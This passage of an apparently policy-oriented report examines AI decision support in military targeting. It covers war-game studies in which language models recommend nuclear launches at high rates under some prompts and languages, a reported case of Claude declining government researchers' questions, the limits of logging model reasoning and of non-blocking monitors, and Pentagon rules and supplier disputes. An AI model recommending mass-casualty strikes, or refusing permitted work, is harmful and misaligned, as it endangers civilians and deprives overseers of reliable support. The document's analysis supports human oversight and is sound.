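| Claude Opus 4.6, Alpha losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sides level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, Alpha far ahead | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
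| GPT-5.2, Alpha far ahead | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Using Japanese made the Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 more restrained in several versions, but other languages could remove restraint. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in about half of its English answers and all of its French and Portuguese answers. The other five models launched in most answers whatever the language. Allies who question the same model in their own languages could receive different advice about the same facts.

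A further test suggests that the language of the model's reasoning matters more than the language of the question. When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of its answers to the English question with no added instruction. For the same question, it launched in 93 per cent of answers when told to do all its analysis in English and 37 per cent when told to analyse it in Japanese.

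Claude Opus 4.6 translated the questions, so differences in translation might explain part of the main result. They cannot explain the difference between 93 and 37 per cent, because the question was in English both times.

Touchent also searched the reasoning for moral terms such as "genocide" and "civilians". When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in one of the 13 English answers that contained such terms and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent chose the terms after looking at the answers, and the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral language may accompany restraint without causing it.

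### Leading a country and advising a planner

Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's, and recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of its answers in Touchent's.

Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27 per cent of games of that length.

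The model's role cannot explain the rest of the difference by itself, because GPT-5.2 was an adviser in Touchent's study, where it launched most often. The rewards differ more clearly between the studies. In Touchent's test, a launch guarantees victory without risk. In Payne's games, the more escalatory move gains territory, while Jensen and colleagues set no score.

The model's role still matters when applying these results to decision support. A model that plays a national leader sets the aim, picks the target and gives the order, and the next turn follows from its actions. A planning assistant would receive its aim from a commander and return several options, which an officer or a lawyer could reject. One unlawful strike among ten suggestions might do no harm if somebody removed it, whereas in Drinkall's simulation the same choice becomes an attack to which five other countries can respond.

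But people do not always reject bad advice. An AI assistant may also be given fewer reasons for restraint than a leader has. Payne's models had to account for retaliation, allies and the other side's next move, but a request for ways to destroy a fuel depot by Friday might include none of these.

The distinction could also fade during a long campaign. If a staff keeps using the same conversation, the model's input will include days of strikes and counter-strikes when it proposes the next attack. That is closer to the late turns in Drinkall's simulations, when civilian strikes became more common, than to the separate questions that Jensen and colleagues asked.

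A fixed list of options makes a model's advice look simpler than it might otherwise be. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the escalation questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all four subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. An officer who needs a conditional plan may therefore get better advice from an open-ended question, though the answers would be harder to compare.

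None of these studies offers a choice like the one between the tanks and the pumping station at the fuel depot. Drinkall's models choose a power station as a target but do not choose the weapon, and most of Payne's steps set the target and the amount of force together. Jensen and colleagues do not specify what a strike would hit. Touchent's only nuclear option destroys an entire country.

The studies therefore cannot show whether models prefer the greatest damage or a limited strike on a particular site. They suggest that the tested models have no fixed preference. The models usually did not choose the most destructive actions in Drinkall's simulations or in the questions from Jensen and colleagues, but several recommended the most destructive action almost every time when Touchent made it the certain way to win. How a staff words the aim of a strike could therefore affect a language model's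 recommendations as much as the penalty for civilian deaths affects those of a conventional optimising program.

A more useful experiment would give models the depot, several weapons and an estimate of who lives across the road, then ask for five ranked plans. Researchers could vary the deadline or the wording of the aim. They could also give experienced planners the same task, which would provide the human comparison that all four studies lack.

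### Choosing a model for military use

Drinkall argues that when an armed force chooses a model for planning, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. Armed forces already face this choice. His examples are Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted to draft courses of action, and Thunderforge, a planning system that American commands in the Pacific and Europe are testing. In his simulations, Llama 3.1 struck a civilian target in four times as many runs as Gemini 2.5.

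These studies give buyers little basis for choosing a model by brand, because the model versions and tests differed. Gemini 2.5 was the least likely to attack civilian sites in Drinkall's simulations, but Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately in Payne's games. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent).

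A model that behaves well on one subject may not do so on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, giving the same answer in all five runs for 72 per cent of the questions, but it still recommended nuclear use in rare cases. General inconsistency therefore does not fully explain those recommendations.

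Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that people will use, including its instructions, documents and tools. They also advise repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the country. Payne's results are a reason to test with and without deadlines, and Touchent's are a reason to test in every language staff will use.

Armed forces would have to repeat the tests after each model update. They should also repeat them whenever the standing instructions change, since adding one sentence about the language of analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

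## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and the nuclear pledges

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing for weapons that select their own targets, but not for software that only proposes targets to a person. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. American commitments on nuclear weapons have a similar gap. They keep a person in charge of the decision to launch, but barely cover the software that might draft the options or judge whether an attack is under way.

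### What the directive requires

The central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars could meet the standard by understanding what it will attack, where and for how long.

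The phrase survived the 2023 revision unchanged. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) called it a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks. Some vagueness is useful because the phrase applies both to a ship's gun, which has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and to a crew sent to bomb a building, which usually has hours. But the vagueness also makes it hard to prove that a system falls short.

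The directive's other requirements are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch its functions on and off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data. Once the weapon is in service, the military must watch for changes that call for new tests.

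The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. A missile fired at a column the operator selected is semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous.

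Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters service. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. LawAI lists a policy on autonomous-weapon waivers among the notable parts of the defence authorization act for 2026.

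Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at equipment and not people. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them.

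### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets but does not fire weapons fits that description. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that it preserves human judgement if it only shapes the use of force.

The boundary is somewhat artificial because the same work can fall on either side of it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or prioritize selected targets. The duties apply when a missile launcher's own computer does this work, but not when a separate program at headquarters does it and sends the launcher coordinates.

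A lawyer could argue that the directive covers a headquarters program like Maven. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons plus the related equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. Maven can send an approved order to an artillery unit, so it might count as related equipment. But the artillery can fire without Maven, which is a good reason to treat them as separate.

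CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. It acknowledges that this would require a new definition.

### Fifty targets and one officer

Suppose a program ranks 50 targets, and an officer reviews the list and approves them all in 40 minutes, an average of 48 seconds each. Aircraft then fire one missile at each approved target, and each missile homes in on its target. The missiles are semi-autonomous weapons, so the directive applies to them.

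| Duty under Directive 3000.09 | Missiles | Ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Design that allows human judgement over force | Yes | No |
| Realistic testing | Yes | No |
| Display that trained operators can understand | Yes | No |
| Technology and data that staff can audit | Yes | No |
| Legal review before purchase | Yes | No |
| Approval by three senior officials | No | No |
| Minimum review time for each target | No | No |
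| Written reason for each approval | No | No |

The officer also has a personal duty, because anyone who authorises the use of a semi-autonomous weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. An investigator might decide that spending 48 seconds on a building with people in it did not meet that standard, but the directive sets no minimum time.

If five of the 50 targets are wrong because the program used old data, all the missiles could still hit the points they were aimed at, leaving their testers with nothing to correct. The strikes might still count as "unintended engagements" under the directive, a term that includes unacceptable harm to civilians. But the duties to test, monitor and repair apply to the missile, even though the error was in the target list.

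A small change to the case triggers the senior review. If the officer instead approves "any rocket launcher in this district" and armed drones choose the launchers themselves, the drones are autonomous weapons, and three senior officials must approve them before development and again before use. Yet an officer who thinks for 40 minutes about one district may exercise more judgement than one who approves 50 separate targets in the same time.

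Redefining the whole kill chain as a weapon system would only partly help. The ranking program would then need realistic testing and an understandable display. But it would still be semi-autonomous, because an officer selects each target, so the three officials would not have to review it.

Some rules still apply to the program. The law of armed conflict binds the officer, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for all its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo turned these principles into six tenets, which include real-time monitoring. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for the GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

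Her team surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. In 2023, the division that helps teach the tenets received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest of the posts.

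### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline was therefore 3 September, which matches the "early September" in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The order alarmed some members of Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

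It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an October account of plans for a new military command for drones and robots, does not mention a revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a December report on the same project, does not mention one either. The department may have missed the date or kept the new text private. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best available guide.

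In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes the document, which Bloomberg reviewed. The doctrine calls present practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

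The change would matter a great deal to the officer with 50 targets if there were time to examine only 30. If a person must initiate each attack, attacks on the other 20 wait, but if the software initiates them and the officer only monitors, they go ahead unless somebody stops them. In that second case, the system would probably count as an autonomous weapon and need the senior review.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This account of current practice is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

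Congress is also considering rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft of the 2027 defence authorization act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of reports on failures and near misses. The records would be very useful in the case of the 50 targets if the final text covers software that is not part of a weapon.

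The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would update the directive itself. As of October, Congress had not settled the final act.

### Human control over nuclear launch

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Among American pledges on nuclear weapons, the review's is one of the earliest and comes closest to covering how a decision is prepared, since "informing" could include a warning of attack or a list of options. But the review did not identify the critical actions, and an officer who merely passes on a computer's conclusion is arguably in the loop.

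Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's agreement gave the commitment diplomatic weight, but it came with no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could let software draft every strike option without breaking it.

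A month later, Congress included a statement of policy in the defence authorization act for 2025. Under section 1638, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards in three areas: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from those in command, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The last two apply once an order exists, and none of the three covers the advice the president receives before deciding.

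Trump's June 2026 memorandum may have weakened the 2022 pledge. The framework issued with Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the steps listed in the 2022 review. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports that Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and ordered new policy on AI in national security systems. The new policy could repeat the ban, and the rescission alone does not show that nuclear practice has changed.

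The Senate committee's draft is firmer than any of these texts. According to Liang, it would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Unlike the draft, her ban would apply to the people and programs that draw up the strike options. Its effect would depend on what it counts as AI, since planners have used computers to assign nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

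Suppose software prepares three options for a nuclear attack and puts one at the top, marked as recommended. The president reads the page for two minutes and approves that option. A person has made the decision, and officers will carry it out by positive human action, so the arrangement satisfies the Lima statement, the 2025 act and the ban in the Senate draft. Eisenhower had full authority over nuclear use in 1960 and still could not get the plan he had asked for.

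### Warning of an attack

Software that assesses warnings could have even more influence than software that drafts options, because it affects whether a president thinks a decision is needed. On 9 November 1979, screens at American warning centres showed what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down.

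That check worked because the sensors were separate from the faulty display. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track missiles in flight. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a given night. If the errors are independent, the chance that both do so is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

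If one program interprets the data from both sensors and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misreading them in the same way, a double false alarm becomes about 100 times as likely, even if the program makes each sensor more reliable by itself. These numbers are invented, but sources could lose their independence in any system that merges them before a person sees them. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less, so the president would have no time to investigate the software.

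General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, described his plans for AI at an intelligence conference in October 2024. He wanted it to help process information faster, modernise nuclear command and communications, and integrate conventional and nuclear forces more closely, but he insisted that the military must never let AI make the decisions. His plan would automate more of the work leading up to a decision while leaving the decision itself to humans, which is also how Admiral Cooper described AI's role in Iran.

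Cotton recognised the danger in those earlier steps. In the same speech he called for research into the unexpected behaviour of AI models, errors that cascade from one model to another, and AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. For example, an intelligence summary written by a language model might reach a nuclear planner through three offices without anyone in them thinking they were using AI for nuclear weapons.

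### Proposals to close the gap

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, whose memo appeared through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. Besides naming an accountable person for each engagement, it would have to:

- have operators carefully review each machine-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle;
- keep logs, including any reasoning that a model writes out in words;
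- conduct a legal review of the software, as it does for weapons.

They also want more money for testing, standards that suppliers must meet, and training for commanders as well as operators.

Naming an accountable person would give investigators a starting point, provided the Pentagon also names whoever is responsible for the scoring rule and the data. Otherwise, the officer who approved the 50 targets may be blamed for an error caused by an outdated map that someone else was responsible for.

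Officers can also easily meet the duty to review each target without reviewing it well, as the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on a name did. A staff could measure how well its reviewers work by adding a few targets it knows to be false to practice lists and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch two out of ten, the review offers little protection, however long it takes.

Logs of a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness, because the model's explanation may not be the actual reason for its choice. A log should also record the data the system used, its software version, the scoring rule's settings and the options it discarded. An investigator could then rerun the case and see whether a different limit would have changed the list.

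If reviewers spent ten minutes on each target at each of three stages, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift. American forces struck that many targets on the first day in Iran. A force that can fly 1,000 strikes in a day can provide that many reviewers, though finding people who know the area and the weapons is harder. Testing is more expensive, and Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds.

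If three people must review a strike on a missile launcher, the launcher may drive away before they finish and then fire at a city. Hegseth made a related argument about delay in a September memo on defences against drones, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. The memo concerns how quickly equipment reaches the troops and does not change the rules for firing it. The reasoning is sound for defences against incoming drones, but if the same rule applied to a list of buildings proposed as targets, approval would become the default because only refusals would need a reason.

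If China's staffs approve machine-drafted strikes in seconds and American staffs take half an hour, the Americans may lose aircraft on the ground. This fear underlies the targeting doctrine's mention of adversaries' advances in AI. The argument for faster review is strongest in the first hours of a war between large powers. It did not fit the later months of the Iran campaign, when American forces were running out of targets and slower review would have done them little harm.

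Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for supervised systems that fire only at equipment to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. The Pentagon could treat decision support similarly, requiring full review for planned strikes on places where civilians may be and a shorter review for responses to missiles or drones already in the air.

It would also have to decide which programs to include, or the rule would cover ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Blanchard and Bruun divide decision support into tools that describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. A rule for tools that recommend targets or weapons would cover the program that ranked the 50 targets, but not a tool that labels a school as a barracks and recommends nothing. The testing duty, at least, would therefore have to cover the tools that supply the labels.

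## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies targeting software could set limits where the government's rules set none. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude, the language model inside Maven. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by banning Claude from its work. But neither limit would have stopped Claude from ranking targets for an officer to approve.

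### From contract talks to a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the early history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

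Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger and essential.

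On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, while the two sides were still negotiating. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei on 4 March, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation later that day. On 6 March the Pentagon gave its staff and contractors 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Claude.

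### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

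In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Officials had claimed that the company might have secret access to Claude after delivery. They later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining argument was that they could not trust Anthropic.

The Washington judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but the law they applied was broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority considered it manipulation to train restrictions into Claude. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law turns on "what Anthropic does,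 not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by the start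 of December.

The rulings settle little about human control, because neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets or how carefully an officer should check its suggestions. Both sides also accepted that the Pentagon could simply have bought its software elsewhere.

### Reliability and elected authority

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly technical. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lack the judgement of trained troops. Anthropic has tested Claude and seen how it fails, so it may know about dangers that a customer has not yet met. If it sold Claude for a task it believed the model could not perform safely, it would share responsibility for any resulting deaths. But Amodei thinks such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with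 the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

Amodei argues that surveillance law is out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent such surveillance. The same reasoning could apply to targeting software, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mostly does not cover, but Amodei did not make that argument.

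The government's case rests on who has the right to make military decisions. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported in April. Voters can remove a president whose conduct of a war they dislike, but they have no vote on a company's usage policy. And if every supplier wrote its own rules, a planner would have to remember which model could be used for which task.

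The Pentagon also worried that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Washington court accepted evidence of two earlier incidents. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic claimed that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would break the company's terms.

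The first is probably the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin discusses. The agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence of how the version built for national security would behave. The second is more troubling for the company, because Amodei had written that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". A warning about the terms might not be an objection, but a commander could reasonably have heard it as one.

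The principle of elected authority gives the Pentagon a strong reason not to depend on a supplier whose limits it rejects, but a weaker reason to forbid every defence contractor from using Claude on Pentagon work, including work unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

### What the refusal left open

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and he listed operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. These terms would allow Claude to rank 50 targets for an officer who then approved them all in 40 minutes.

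Michael has described the terms as much stricter. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic does not allow "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. A ban on battlefield management might well cover ranking targets. Michael may have been describing restrictions that Anthropic had offered to drop, since Lin found that the company insisted on keeping only two. The court papers call the weapons restriction a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare", which could be read more broadly than Amodei's definition, but Anthropic has not publicly claimed that the ban covers a list approved by a person.

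The reliability argument also applies, to some extent, when a person approves the strike. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch two in ten of the mistakes, 40 wrong targets remain. If they catch nine in ten, five remain. Anthropic's terms treat these two cases alike, although human review makes an unreliable model only slightly safer in the first and much safer in the second.

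Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, makes a broader version of this objection in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. She argues that Anthropic's limit seems to treat a person's presence as the central safeguard. She distinguishes control, which includes being able to step in on time, from judgement, which means assessing whether a particular attack is lawful in its circumstances. An officer who can refuse a strike by pressing a button has control, but may know too little to exercise judgement.

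Villar's reasoning depends on how the software prepares a target. It selects the features it identifies as relevant and combines them into a profile that is ready for attack. The officer sees the profile without the surrounding facts needed to interpret it. For example, a civilian who joins in the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part. A profile based on his phone and past movements may show a link to fighters but not what he is doing when the missile arrives. Villar concludes that such systems can weaken human judgement as much as autonomous weapons do, and that the officer's approval makes them look more legitimate to the public.

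Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Villar. One possible answer is that commanders relied on finished target folders long before AI and did not investigate every fact themselves. If a summary always prevented judgement, most of them would never have exercised any, so her claim is too strong as a general rule. An officer who can open the original images, question an analyst and delay the strike may be able to recover the missing context, and some checks on Gospel and Lavender reportedly took hours. But an officer with less than a minute per target can do none of this, so her criticism applies to the hurried approvals that Anthropic's terms would allow.

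She accepts software that only presents information and leaves people to decide which targets are lawful. That boundary is hard to keep, because a search tool that shows ten of 10,000 buildings has already influenced the choice. She also describes the spread of decision support as an attempt to legitimise controversial weapons. Maven's origins suggest a simpler reason for the spread, a shortage of analysts.

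### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order meant that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept "any lawful use". Axios reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to this standard for classified systems.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Trump's ban and published some of the wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That condition may exclude very little, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. A properly reviewed autonomous weapon might therefore satisfy both the directive and the contract.

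OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI can see more of how its models are used than Anthropic could with its own.

Google's agreement reportedly comes closest to mentioning decision support. The Information reported in April 2026 that the contract allowed Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", but stated that it should not be used for autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful operations and required the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Google has not published the contract, so outsiders can't check the wording.

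None of these terms clearly forbids the 50-target list. Google's reported wording might at least let someone question whether 40 minutes was enough for "appropriate" oversight, but the Pentagon would decide. Anthropic's limit on weapons was firmer than OpenAI's because it did not depend on Pentagon policy. The companies differed much less on ranking targets for human approval than their public quarrel suggested.

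### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer broke the terms, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from the Pentagon, a partner company or a leak.

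Even a supplier that discovered a breach might not be able to stop it in time. The fastest court ruling in Anthropic's favour came 17 days after it sued. At the average pace of the Iran campaign's first 38 days, American forces would strike about 5,800 targets in 17 days.

A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This works even if the supplier cannot see the customer's network, because the refusal is part of the model that the customer receives. But a request often doesn't show how the answer will be used. A request to rank 50 sets of coordinates looks the same whether an officer will study the list for a day or a program will send it straight to armed drones. Claude would have to refuse both or rely on what the user said about human review.

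Refusals can also block legitimate work, which the Pentagon feared, though military testers could look for this before a model enters service. Anthropic told the court that the government tests every model before deployment, and that the company can influence Claude's military use only before then. The Washington ruling also makes it legally risky to limit a model's use through training. Trained refusals are the only limits Anthropic has that work inside a classified network, but the court counted them as manipulating the product. A contractor that writes limits into its contract but not its model may now be less likely to be excluded, though its limits would be much easier to ignore.

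Anthropic could not switch Claude off once the Pentagon had installed it. It could refuse to supply later versions, but Amodei promised a smooth handover to avoid disrupting military operations. Hegseth also ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. The Pentagon went on using Claude in the Iran war, but by November, according to Freedom Bunker, Michael said it no longer used Claude for "war activities".

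A supplier's threat to withdraw is strongest when the customer has no alternative, but Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Withdrawal kept Anthropic out of uses it opposed, but it did not require the Pentagon to review targets more carefully. It also ended whatever influence the company had over the software officers would use next.

A supplier that wanted to improve human review would have to negotiate how that review is done before delivery. It could ask the Pentagon to measure how many planted errors officers catch, and to keep logs that an independent inspector with security clearance could read. It could also publish how often its model misidentifies targets in tests. These conditions would still depend on the Pentagon's cooperation, but unlike a ban on fully autonomous weapons, they would cover an officer with 50 targets to review.

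## The law of armed conflict and proposals to extend it

An officer who approves a strike drafted by software has the same legal duties as one whose staff drafted it by hand. The fullest statement of those duties is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The precautions it requires are binding on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they apply regardless of what the software supplier's terms allow or whether the software counts as a weapon.

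### What the approving officer must do

| Duty | Protocol I | Rule in the Red Cross study of custom |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | Articles 48, 51, 52 | 1, 7 |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
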